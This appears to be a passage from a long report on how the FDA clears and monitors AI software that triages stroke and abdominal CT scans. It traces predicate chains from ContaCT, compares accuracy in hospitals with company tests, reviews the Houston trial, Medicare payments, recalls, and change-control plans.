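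A fixed floor prevents the gradual decline that direct comparison with the predicate can allow. If the FDA let each new product be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall from 90 to 80 percent after five products without any single step looking serious. A floor holds every product to the same minimum, regardless of how its predicate performed.

But the FDA can also clear a product that performs noticeably worse than its predicate. Rapid CTA 360, cleared in July 2025, had a specificity of 89.0 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for its predicate, Rapid LVO. If one scan in ten shows a blockage, that means about 99 false alerts per 1,000 scans instead of 40. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tests used different scans and Rapid CTA 360 has a harder task, covering smaller arteries. A hospital that replaces Rapid LVO with Rapid CTA 360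 would still have to deal with the extra alerts.

### From a blocked artery to a hemorrhage and back

Rapid CTA 360 belongs to a line of products that goes back to ContaCT. Each one used the product above it as its predicate.

| Product | Cleared | What changed from the predicate | Sensitivity / specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BriefCase | August 2018 | Hemorrhage instead of LVO, CT without dye, alert to a radiologist | 93.6% / 92.3% |
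| Rapid ICH | March 2020 | Alerts by email and phone as well | 89.9% / 94.3% |
| Rapid LVO | July 2020 | LVO instead of hemorrhage, CTA, conventional algorithm instead of machine learning | 97.0% / 95.6% |
| Rapid CTA 360 | July 2025 | AI algorithm, more and smaller arteries | 92.1% / 89.0% |
| Rapid VO | July 2026 | Fewer arteries, a plan for later changes | 95.6% / 90.5% |

The predicate chain went from an LVO detector to a hemorrhage detector and back to an LVO detector. iSchemaView could have named ContaCT as the predicate for Rapid LVO, since both detect the same condition on the same kind of scan. It instead named its own hemorrhage detector, which shares a software platform with Rapid LVO. The law allows that choice, but a reader who looks up only Rapid LVO's predicate finds no data on LVOs.

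The original argument for ContaCT did not cover most of the arteries that Rapid CTA 360 added. Rapid LVO covered the end of the internal carotid and M1. According to the summary on Innolitics, Rapid CTA 360 also covers the smaller branches M2 and M3, the arteries to the front and back of the brain, and those that supply the brainstem. iSchemaView acknowledged "minor differences in intended use" but said there were no additional risks. The thrombectomy trials the FDA cited in 2018 were about large arteries near the front of the brain, so they do not show that a patient with a clot in a small branch gains as much from an early alert.

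The definition of a blockage also changed. In a 2022 revision of Rapid LVO, described on Innolitics, iSchemaView counted severe narrowing of the artery as a blockage. In 2026, it left 32 cases of severe narrowing out of the main analysis for Rapid VO, according to the FDA's clearance summary (2026).

This choice had a large effect on the result. Rapid VO's sensitivity was 95.6 percent without those cases and 86.9 percent with them, which implies that the software flagged only about 18 of the 32. It makes sense to report the two groups separately, because a narrowed artery still lets some blood through and may need different treatment, and the company published both figures. But the main results from 2022 and 2026 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

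The Rapid VO summary also gives details that ContaCT's lacked. Sensitivity was 97.6 percent for the internal carotid, 100 percent for M1, 95.7 percent for M2 and 84.2 percent for the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The basilar figure is based on 19 cases, with a confidence interval of 62.4 to 94.5 percent. The training and test scans came from different hospitals. For speed, the FDA document gives a threshold of 196 seconds and a mean of 3.3 minutes, or 198 seconds. If the threshold applied to the mean, Rapid VO passed only because the unrounded mean was slightly below 198 seconds.

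### From the head to the abdomen

Because the regulation doesn't mention a particular organ, companies soon used the category for products that look for conditions outside the brain. According to Innolitics, Aidoc had clearance by April 2019 for a version of BriefCase that also looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The FDA cleared Viz.AI's product for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, in March 2023, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023). In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc product for body CT that checks for several conditions.

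a2z-Unified-Triage, made by a2z Radiology AI, looks for seven conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including acute pancreatitis and small bowel obstruction. Its predicate, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, analyzes CT scans of the head. *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, by the consultancy Innolitics, explains that the two products were found equivalent despite the difference in anatomy because both are AI triage software under the same regulation. It adds that this has happened more than once.

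The FDA then cleared two more a2z products in the fall of 2026. It first cleared a2z-Abdo-Triage for conditions such as appendicitis, kidney injury and ureteral stones (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Two months later, it cleared a2z-Omni-Triage for nine findings, including bowel perforation, pelvic fractures and pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Neither article names the predicate, so it is unclear whether either product used ContaCT or the first a2z program.

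Software that checks for many conditions puts the 80 percent goal in a different light. For a2z-Unified-Triage, the company again aimed for more than 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, according to Innolitics. Suppose a program has a specificity of exactly 80 percent for each of seven conditions, and its errors are independent. The chance that a patient with none of the conditions sets off at least one false alert is

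1 − 0.80⁷ ≈ 0.79, or 79 percent.

Such a program would be useless for triage because it would flag nearly every scan. The actual product did much better, at least for small bowel obstruction, with a specificity of 98.1 percent and a sensitivity of 88.9 percent in a test on 675 cases. If its specificity were 98.1 percent for all seven conditions, it would falsely flag about 13 percent of patients who had none of them. If a hospital used all three a2z products, which cover 26 findings between them, the share would be about 39 percent at the same specificity.

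The true shares would probably be lower because real errors are not independent. A blurred scan, for example, can cause the software to make errors about several organs at once. But a goal that made sense for one blocked artery is far too low for a program that checks for many conditions. The radiologist cares about how many scans the software flags in total and how many of those patients need urgent attention.

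### What passes along the chain

Critics of the 510(k) process worried about chains like these long before AI triage existed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a review requested by the FDA. Its committee concluded that comparing a device with a predicate generally cannot establish that the device is safe and effective. One reason was that many of the oldest predicates had been on sale since before 1976 and had never been reviewed for safety and effectiveness. The committee recommended replacing the process, though it did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

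Gradual change is a problem for products descended from ContaCT, but unreviewed predicates are not, because the FDA examined ContaCT itself. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from a device without AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed from one device to the next, which the researchers considered a safety concern. Both patterns later appeared in Rapid CTA 360, an AI product whose immediate predicate used a conventional algorithm and covered fewer arteries.

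The best reply to this objection is in the special controls, which require each maker to test its own software. iSchemaView could not rely on Aidoc's 198 scans to show that Rapid ICH detects bleeding, so it ran a test on 336 of its own. It tested again on CTAs for Rapid LVO, and again for each later product. A weak algorithm would therefore have been exposed at its own step, whatever its predicate had achieved. (Viz.AI's 2022 submission for a renamed ContaCT had no new performance data, but it concerned a change to the indications.)

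This is a substantial protection, and the older devices that concerned the Institute of Medicine often lacked it. It works well for accuracy, which a company can measure on stored scans, but less well for the claim that an earlier alert helps patients, which few of the later companies tested even indirectly.

The public cannot always check the clinical evidence for these devices. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 authorizations and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43 percent. Only 22 of those 521 had been tested in a randomized trial. A company without published data may still have tested its product, since the FDA may have seen results that the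 public summary omits.

By that standard, the triage products are better than average, because their summaries nearly always include a test on patients' scans. But some details in the summaries are unreliable. HALO's summary gives 348 scans collected and 364 patients remaining after exclusions, which cannot both be right. Rapid VO's gives the number of development cases as 631 in one place and 6,264 in another. The safety paragraph in Rapid ICH's summary names a different product, RAPID ASPECTS.

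Such slips do not show that the software is unsafe, and the FDA reviews far more than the summary. The larger gap is that the companies borrow from ContaCT the premise that earlier review helps patients. Viz.AI could cite published research on the value of treating an LVO sooner. One of the ten findings in a2z-Abdo-Triage is a large volume of ascites, fluid that collects in the abdomen, often over weeks because of liver disease. A test on stored scans can show that the software recognizes the fluid, but not that the patient benefits when a radiologist reads the scan 40 minutes earlier, or that the benefit is worth the delay for the next patient in the queue.

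## What studies and safety reports found once hospitals used the software

In 2020, Medicare had to decide whether ContaCT substantially improved patient care. The FDA had not required Viz.AI to prove this. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient stay based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital earns nothing extra by using new software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can make a temporary add-on payment for a new technology, and Viz.AI had applied for one.

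### What Medicare paid for

CMS applies three criteria, according to a summary of the payment rule by the consultancy Health Policy Alternatives (2020). The technology must be new, it must cost enough to make the fixed payment inadequate, and it must substantially improve diagnosis or treatment compared with what is already available. A company can meet the last criterion by showing that its product diagnoses a condition earlier than existing methods and that the diagnosis affects how doctors manage the patient. It can also show better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter hospital stays.

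The FDA had accepted earlier notification as ContaCT's benefit and weighed it against the risks. CMS does not use the FDA's standards of safety and effectiveness for this decision, and it counts an earlier finding only if it changes the patient's care. But CMS accepts many kinds of evidence, including unpublished studies, case studies, white papers and letters from medical associations, so a company can meet this more demanding criterion without a controlled trial.

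CMS questioned whether ContaCT was new. It doubted that streamlining a hospital's workflow or using an algorithm counted as a new mechanism. It also asked whether a software update could make an old product new again, and whether a competitor's better algorithm would count as new if it achieved the same result. Viz.AI replied that the FDA reserves the De Novo route for novel devices, and that ContaCT works by triage and notification, for which AI is necessary but not sufficient. A later company would struggle to convince Medicare that its product worked in a new way after telling the FDA that the product was substantially equivalent to ContaCT.

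CMS approved the add-on payment for ContaCT in September 2020, one of seven applications approved among the 12 still eligible. The American College of Radiology's *CMS' New Technology Add-On Payment Ruling* describes it as the first such payment for a company selling medical AI software and gives the maximum as $1,040 per use.

The add-on is 65 percent of the technology's cost or 65 percent of the hospital's loss on the stay, whichever is less. The $1,040 maximum implies that CMS put the software's cost at $1,600 per patient. Suppose Medicare's fixed payment for a stay is $20,000:

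| Hospital's cost for the stay | Loss | Add-on payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $19,000 | None | $0 |
| $21,000 | $1,000 | $650 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $1,040 |

Viz.AI expected about half of the Medicare patients whose scans it analyzed for a suspected ischemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) to qualify for the Medicare payment, according to AuntMinnie's *Will Medicare reimbursement propel radiology AI market?* The payment had no annual limit per hospital. It was for analyzing the scan, so a hospital could collect it whether or not the software's result was right or sped up treatment. CMS later renewed the payment for fiscal year 2022.

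Devices in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which speeds up the review of promising products for serious conditions, had an easier route to the add-on. From fiscal year 2021, once the FDA had authorized them, they only had to meet the cost criterion and did not need evidence of clinical improvement. CMS is now eliminating this route and will require that evidence, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), published by an association of hospital finance managers.

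### Accuracy outside the company's test

In Viz.AI's 2017 test, half the scans showed an LVO and 89 percent of the alerts were correct. In hospitals, a smaller share of scans show an LVO. *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* describes an evaluation of Viz LVO (ContaCT's later name) on 650 CTAs, which found a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 94 percent. The software missed 23 LVOs and sent 31 false alerts. These figures imply that roughly one scan in five showed an LVO and that the software correctly flagged about 105 of 128.

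Seventy-seven percent of the alerts were correct. With the software's 2017 accuracy and the same rate of LVO, about 68 percent would have been correct. The hospital's share was higher because the software's specificity was higher there. Its sensitivity was lower than the 87.8 percent in the company's test, but with only 128 LVOs, the difference could be due to chance.

Sixteen of the 31 false alerts came from atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits that narrows arteries. In these patients the software had found a real abnormality, but not a blockage. A specialist who opened such a scan would still have to spend time ruling out an emergency procedure.

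The 82 percent leaves out 41 scans that the software could not process. If one in five of those patients also had an LVO, the software missed about eight more LVOs and caught about 77 percent of the total.

The longest time to notification without the software was 116 minutes, compared with a maximum processing time of 8 minutes. The average saving was about 27 minutes, but the time saved varied widely. The patients with the most to gain are those whose scans would otherwise wait longest, perhaps because the radiologist is busy or nobody suspects a large clot.

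*Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023) reported that Rapid LVO, a rival product, had a sensitivity of 96 percent at the University of California, Irvine, but only 53 percent of its alerts were correct. In the head-to-head comparison of two products, 45 percent of Rapid LVO's alerts were correct. A specialist using it at these hospitals could expect about half of its alerts to be false.

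The most recent pooled analysis, the 2026 review *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, covers 10,937 patients. Average sensitivity across the studies was 87 percent (confidence interval 76 to 93 percent), almost the same as ContaCT's in 2017. But results varied widely between studies, and the review linked some of the variation to the product, the type of AI and the region.

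The review also pooled the positive likelihood ratio and found that an alert multiplied the odds of an LVO by 9.55. If one patient in ten has an LVO, the odds rise from 1:9 before an alert to about 1.06:1 after it, a probability of 51 percent. Calculating the same probability from the pooled sensitivity and specificity gives 66 percent. The two results differ because the researchers averaged each measure separately across very different studies. A hospital would learn more by checking a few hundred of its own scans than by relying on either average.

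Viz.AI's test predicted the software's accuracy in hospitals fairly well. Hospital studies found somewhat more misses or more false alerts, depending on the product and the patients, but no sharp drop in accuracy. It is less clear how much earlier patients were treated.

### Before and after the software

Most studies of the software's effect compare patients treated before a hospital installed it with patients treated afterward. One such study, by Field and colleagues, is summarized in the review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* and included 262 thrombectomy patients at one regional stroke center between January 2020 and March 2022. After the center adopted Viz.AI's software, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 15 minutes. Transfers from outlying hospitals that used the software took 37 minutes less.

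The software could plausibly help transferred patients more, because an alert that puts the images on a distant specialist's phone can shorten several steps in the transfer. At a center that performs thrombectomy, the stroke team may already be with the patient when the scan ends, so the alert may save less time.

The review *Current Stroke Solutions Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a smaller study of 43 patients, by Hassan and colleagues, in which a delay fell from 132.5 to 110 minutes. The review calls this delay "door-to-needle time," which normally means the wait for a clot-dissolving drug. The figures probably refer to transfers instead, because more than two hours would be unusually long for that wait and Hassan's early paper on the software was about transfer times.

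A more recent study also found that the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy was shorter after a hospital installed Viz LVO. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 thrombectomy patients from the two years before the July 2020 installation with 138 from the two years after. At least one author was affiliated with Viz.ai, which had a direct interest in the result.

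Soun and colleagues, who all worked for the University of California, found no significant change in the time from arrival to treatment after the hospital began using Rapid LVO. Some patient outcomes were better before the hospital had the software. The study shows that accurate alerts don't automatically lead to faster treatment, but one study of a different product can't show whether independence from the company explains the contrast.

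Trends over time complicate all these comparisons. Hospitals constantly work to shorten treatment times, partly because their accreditation as stroke centers depends on them. In the study by Akhter and colleagues, the midpoint of the later period came two years after the midpoint of the earlier one. If treatment times had been falling by three minutes a year anyway, the later patients would have started treatment six minutes sooner even without the software. The COVID-19 pandemic also began shortly before the hospital installed the software, and it could have lengthened or shortened treatment times.

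### The randomized trial in Houston

A randomized trial can separate the software's effect from such trends. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial of Viz.AI's software at four stroke centers in the Houston area from January 2021 to February 2022.

The researchers did not randomize individual patients because they feared that emergency staff who did not know whether to expect an alert might make mistakes. They were also reluctant to withhold software that the FDA had authorized and for which Medicare paid extra. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the Medicare payment as recognition of improved patient outcomes. Medicare's decision to pay extra, which was based on the early studies, thus made it harder to run a stronger study.

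The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually gets the software but at a different time. All four hospitals sent their scans to Viz.AI's server from the start, while the alerts, phone images and group messaging stayed off. After about four months, the researchers began turning these features on at one hospital at a time, six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare. For several months, some hospitals had alerts while others did not, so a trend affecting all four would show up in both groups.

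The trial included 243 patients who came directly to one of the emergency departments with an LVO and had a thrombectomy. Of these, 103 arrived after their hospital had started using the software. The other 140 formed the comparison group, including nine who arrived during the two-week changeover. Including those nine could have made the software's effect look slightly smaller than it was.

| | Before software | After software | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
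| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | 100 min | 88 min | −11.2 min (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| Median time from start of CT to start of thrombectomy | 85 min | 72 min | −9.8 min (−16.9 to −2.6) |
| Median time from arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 min | 28 min | −3.5 min (−9.1 to 2.2) |
| Median hospital stay | 7 days | 6 days | −0.4 days (−2.6 to 1.7) |
| Deaths | 31% | 13% | not given |
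| Living independently at 90 days | 32% | 42% | odds ratio 1.3 (0.42 to 4.0) |

The main result was that the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes. The adjusted differences in times and hospital stay account for age, sex, stroke severity and differences between the hospitals. Nearly all of the reduction came after the CT scan began, when an alert could help.

Treatment with clot-dissolving drugs did not become significantly faster. Doctors can give these drugs without knowing whether a large artery is blocked, so an LVO alert should make little difference to how soon patients receive them. If the hospitals had become quicker at everything, this treatment should have become clearly faster too. The result supports the view that the software package caused the time savings, although the confidence interval is wide enough to allow some general improvement.

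When the researchers also adjusted for the month of the trial, as experts recommend for this design, the estimate barely changed, at 11.3 minutes, but the confidence interval widened to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. With only four hospitals, the statistical model may also have underestimated the uncertainty. The software therefore probably saved a modest amount of time, but how much is quite uncertain.

The study also can't show how much of the time saved came from the AI, because the hospitals received the alerts together with a phone viewer and a secure group chat for the whole stroke team. Viz.AI's staff also held two days of training at each hospital and joined weekly meetings. The researchers suggest that the chat helped different teams work at the same time, and that people may have moved faster because colleagues could see their progress. A hospital that bought the algorithm without the messaging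 and training might save less time.

The trial's authors all worked for UTHealth Houston or the Memorial Hermann hospital system, and none lists Viz.AI as an employer. Before the software, the Houston hospitals were fairly typical in speed. Their time from arrival to thrombectomy was 100 minutes, and two national studies cited in the trial found medians of 100 and 108 minutes.

The trial excluded patients transferred from other hospitals. Doctors usually decide on thrombectomy before the transfer, and these patients go directly to the procedure room when they arrive. Excluding them was sensible for a trial of emergency departments, but it left out the group with the 37-minute gain in the before-and-after study. Transferred patients may benefit more from the software, but the evidence for them is weaker.

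### Did patients do better?

Deaths fell from 44 among 140 patients to 13 among 103, a relative reduction of about 60 percent. Saving 11 minutes is very unlikely to have caused such a large drop, since that would make the software one of the most effective treatments in stroke care. The researchers said the explanation was not clear.

Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the difference in deaths. The share of patients with a clot in the internal carotid artery fell from 21 percent before the software to 13 percent after, and the share with one in the basilar artery fell from 6 percent to 2 percent. The later patients also had slightly less damage on their first brain scan. The comparison of deaths did not adjust for these differences. Mortality was one of several safety measures, and the trial was designed to test a different outcome.

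The share of patients living independently after 90 days rose from 32 to 42 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). The researchers probably had 90-day results for only some of the 243 patients, because a difference of this size across all of them would have given a p-value of about 0.11. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.42 to 4.0, includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

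A trial this small could not have detected the expected improvement anyway. According to SWIFT-EVT, each hour saved multiplies the odds of living independently by 1.25. Saving 11.2 minutes would multiply them by

1.25^(11.2/60) ≈ 1.04.

If 40 out of 100 patients would have lived independently without the software, about 41 would with it. A trial that randomized individual patients would need roughly 38,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The lack of a significant improvement in Houston is therefore not evidence that earlier treatment failed to help.

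One extra independent patient per 100 is a small effect, but it would matter across thousands of thrombectomies. The estimate also assumes that saving time benefits everyday patients as much as it did the patients in SWIFT-EVT. The Houston researchers point out that thrombectomy trials selected patients by age, severity and time since the stroke, whereas their own study included nearly everyone treated through the emergency department.

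### Fifty-one minutes became about ten

In Viz.AI's 2017 test, ContaCT's notification came 51.4 minutes sooner than a radiologist's call. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Diagnosis and Management of Stroke* describes the shorter notification time as a sign of more efficient clinical workflow. In Houston, the time from CT to thrombectomy fell by 9.8 minutes, about a fifth of the time saved in Viz.AI's test.

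The Houston hospitals may have had less delay to cut, so their results don't mean that Viz.AI measured notification times wrongly. Before they used the software, half their patients began thrombectomy within 85 minutes of the start of the CT scan. If specialists had waited 59 minutes for a call, as in Viz.AI's 44 cases, they would have had only 26 minutes left to decide on treatment, assemble a team and prepare the patient. More likely, the specialists usually heard about the clot sooner, or the team started preparing before the call.

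An alert that arrives 50 minutes earlier does not lead to earlier treatment if the team still has to wait for a procedure room. Group messaging can shorten that wait by alerting the people who prepare the room, which may be why the package in Houston saved time.

The trial's 9.8-minute average also covers every eligible thrombectomy patient at a hospital with ContaCT, including any who triggered no alert because the software missed their clots. Viz.AI's comparison covered only clots that the software had detected.

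Meretoja estimated that each minute saved gives a patient 4.2 days of healthy life. At that rate, the 11.2 minutes saved from arrival to treatment would add about 47 days per patient, while the 51.4 minutes from the company's test would have added about 216. The FDA official who said in 2018 that the software could shorten the time to treatment was probably right, but a hospital that expected to save close to an hour would have saved much less.

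### The FDA's letter to doctors

In an April 11, 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA said information from real-world use suggested that some providers might not know what LVO software was for. The agency did not name a product or say how many patients had been harmed.

The FDA warned against using the software for diagnosis, for instance by treating a scan without an alert as normal, and against relying on it for arteries it was not designed to check. Either mistake could delay or prevent a diagnosis, and the agency said misuse could lead to a patient's injury or death.

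The second situation can be common. In the Houston trial, one third of patients had clots somewhere other than the internal carotid or M1, the two places covered by the main example in Viz.AI's patent. They included 51 patients with clots in M2 and 11 with clots in the basilar artery. Another study had found that Viz LVO detected only 49 percent of M2 clots. Doctors considered these patients suitable for thrombectomy. If a hospital's software checks only the carotid and M1, a missing alert does not rule out clots elsewhere.

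The FDA advised providers to check the label to see which arteries their software covers, and to ask the manufacturer if they were unsure. It also repeated that the software does not remove scans from the radiologist's queue and cannot rule out an LVO. The 2018 decision had relied on these safeguards, but four years later the agency was no longer confident that all users understood them.

The letter was a reminder and added no new legal requirements. The FDA said it was working with makers to inform users and was continuing to evaluate imaging software in real-world use. It also acknowledged that the software's performance in clinical practice may not match the data companies submit before sale.

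On July 26, 2023, the FDA added a study by Kunst and colleagues of LVO software in real-world use to the page and left its recommendations unchanged. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reported the update as a new letter and noted that the FDA had funded the study. The concern about users was already in the 2022 text.

### Why errors rarely become adverse-event reports

The letter asked doctors to report problems through MedWatch, the FDA's system for voluntary reports. The law requires hospitals to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. Makers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

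These rules work best when a device visibly fails, such as a pump that stops or a catheter that breaks. LVO software can fail less visibly, by sending no alert for a patient with a blocked artery. If the radiologist finds the clot 40 minutes later and the specialist removes it, but the patient leaves the hospital with a weak arm, nobody can tell whether the arm would have recovered with earlier treatment. The staff may not notice the missing alert, because the radiologist calls them about the clot, as would happen without the software.

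Even if someone notices a missed LVO, the software may not have malfunctioned. ContaCT's published sensitivity was 87.8 percent, so a hospital should expect it to miss about one LVO in eight. To show that the software is doing worse than that, a hospital would need to record a series of misses and compare them with its total number of LVOs.

When a doctor wrongly takes the absence of an alert as reassurance, the hospital may attribute the delay to human error, because the label says the software is not for diagnosis, and therefore see no device problem to report. In its letter, the FDA treats the same behavior as a risk of using these devices.

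A false alert is even less likely to lead to a report. The specialist opens the scan, sees no blocked artery and goes back to work. If the interruption delays another patient's care, that patient's record will probably not mention the software. If specialists gradually stop responding to alerts, there is no single event to report.

If a network takes 2,000 stroke CTAs a year and 10 percent show LVOs, ContaCT would miss about 24 LVOs and send about 187 false alerts a year at its 2017 accuracy. The network could file no reports and still be following the rules, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the software is wrong. To measure that, a hospital has to compare the alerts with the radiologists' final readings for every scan, as researchers do in accuracy studies.

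### Recalls

Recalls are another measure of safety, since a maker may correct or withdraw a device before anyone is injured. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled at least once. These 60 accounted for 182 recalls, because the researchers counted each combination of a recall number and a device as a separate recall.

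The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which software that only reads scans could hardly cause. The FDA's list of AI devices includes equipment as well as standalone software, so the study's recall rate is a poor estimate of the rate for products like ContaCT.

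Lee and colleagues found that 43.4 percent of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were new in 2024, and one cleared in 2023 had not been on the market long enough to have a late recall.

Their survival analysis deals with this problem by following each device only for as long as it had been on sale. It found that 96.6 percent of devices had no recall in the first year, 93.5 percent had none by the third and 91.8 percent had none by the fifth. First recalls were still most common in year one, when they affected about 3.4 percent of devices, compared with roughly 1.6 percent a year in the next two years and 0.9 percent a year in the two years after that.

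Devices without publicly reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may explain the result for public companies. Large public companies may also sell more complicated equipment, or have better systems for finding faults and announcing recalls.

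A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Lee and colleagues had taken the recall data from the FDA's public database.

They propose that the FDA either require prospective testing, in which a company follows patients forward from the start of the study, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Their results give some support for requiring clinical validation, but little for preferring a prospective trial to a retrospective test on stored scans. Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective test and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. ContaCT and most later triage products had retrospective tests, so they would not be in the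 group with the highest average.

The study also excluded software updates that makers did not label as recalls. If a company finds that its LVO detector misses too many clots in the M2 segment and fixes the problem in a routine update, the flaw may have affected patients for years without appearing in the adverse-event reports or the recall count.

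## How authorized AI software may be changed

In 2017, Viz.AI tested the accuracy of version 1.0 of ContaCT, which sent an alert when the line through the artery was shorter than 60 mm. If the company later retrained the part that finds the arteries, or lowered the threshold to 55 mm, the software would miss different clots and raise different false alarms. The published sensitivity of 87.8 percent would then apply only to the old version, which hospitals would no longer be using.

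A company needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device," or a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates this rule. The company first judges for itself whether a change meets this standard. If it decides that the change is minor, it documents the change in its own quality records and can release the update without asking the agency.

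*FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This is awkward for AI software, which companies improve by retraining it on more scans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median wait for AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 was 151 days. At that rate, a company that retrained its software twice a year and filed each time would spend about 300 days waiting each year. Companies generally sell "locked" software, which does not learn from the scans it processes and changes only when the company releases a new version.

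### Viz LVO in 2022

In September 2022, Viz.AI filed a 510(k) for ContaCT under the software's new name, Viz LVO, with ContaCT as the predicate (K223042). It was a Special 510(k), which a company can use to change its own device when well-established methods can check the change. The FDA cleared it in 22 days.

The algorithm and the arteries it examined stayed the same, according to the summary on Innolitics. Viz.AI added a sentence to the indications for use saying that the software analyzes M1 and the end of the internal carotid, and it added notices about the software's limits to the phone app. The company supplied no new accuracy data, only software tests showing that the notices appeared as intended.

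A new accuracy test would have added little because the algorithm had not changed. Five months earlier, the FDA had told doctors in a letter that some users might not know which arteries their software covered. The two changes address that problem, though the summary does not mention the letter.

K223042 was therefore a change in wording. If Viz.AI had retrained the algorithm to find clots in M2 as well, it would have needed new scans and a new test, and the review would probably have taken much longer than 22 days.

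### From a discussion paper to a law

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing some changes in advance. A company would include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original submission, describing the changes it planned and the tests each new version would have to pass. If the FDA agreed to the plan, the company could later make those changes without filing again.

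Congress wrote the idea into law on December 29, 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The act added section 515C to the device statute. Under that section, a company does not need a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared. The FDA may also set performance requirements for each change and require the company to notify users if the device does not work as the plan intended.

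The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), it describes the same three parts as the 2024 version and has the same number of worked examples. Unlike the statute, neither version is binding.

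### What a plan contains

The first part lists the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of them, each specific enough to test. The company also has to say whether it will make each change by hand or let the software update itself, how often updates may come, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four matters for each change:

- where the new training and test scans will come from, and how the company will keep them apart
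- which parts of the software it may retrain, and what would prompt it to do so
- how it will test the new version, including the pass mark
- how it will release the update, inform users, revise the label and, where appropriate, monitor the results

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the software will work worse for some groups of patients. The manufacturer also has to consider the changes together, because two updates that are harmless on their own could interact badly.

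The company has to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This prevents the gradual decline that could occur if each version had to match only the one before it.

### Adding a scanner to a stroke alert

One of the FDA's invented examples is a triage program that flags chest X-rays showing a misplaced feeding tube. Its plan allows the company to retrain it for higher sensitivity and to add new models of X-ray machine. A stroke alert could have a similar plan. (Viz ICH, for instance, was cleared only for scans from GE machines.)

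Suppose the FDA has authorized an LVO detector for one brand of CT scanner, on which its sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The plan lists one change, adding a second brand. The new scanner may show the dye slightly dimmer, which could make an open artery look blocked.

Under this plan, the company collects stroke CTAs from the second scanner brand at four hospitals that supplied no training scans. It continues until it has 150 scans with an LVO and 150 without, as judged by neuroradiologists. If one scan in ten shows an LVO, the company will have to review about 1,500 scans. It may retrain the step that finds the arteries, using scans from other hospitals, but it may not change the alert threshold.

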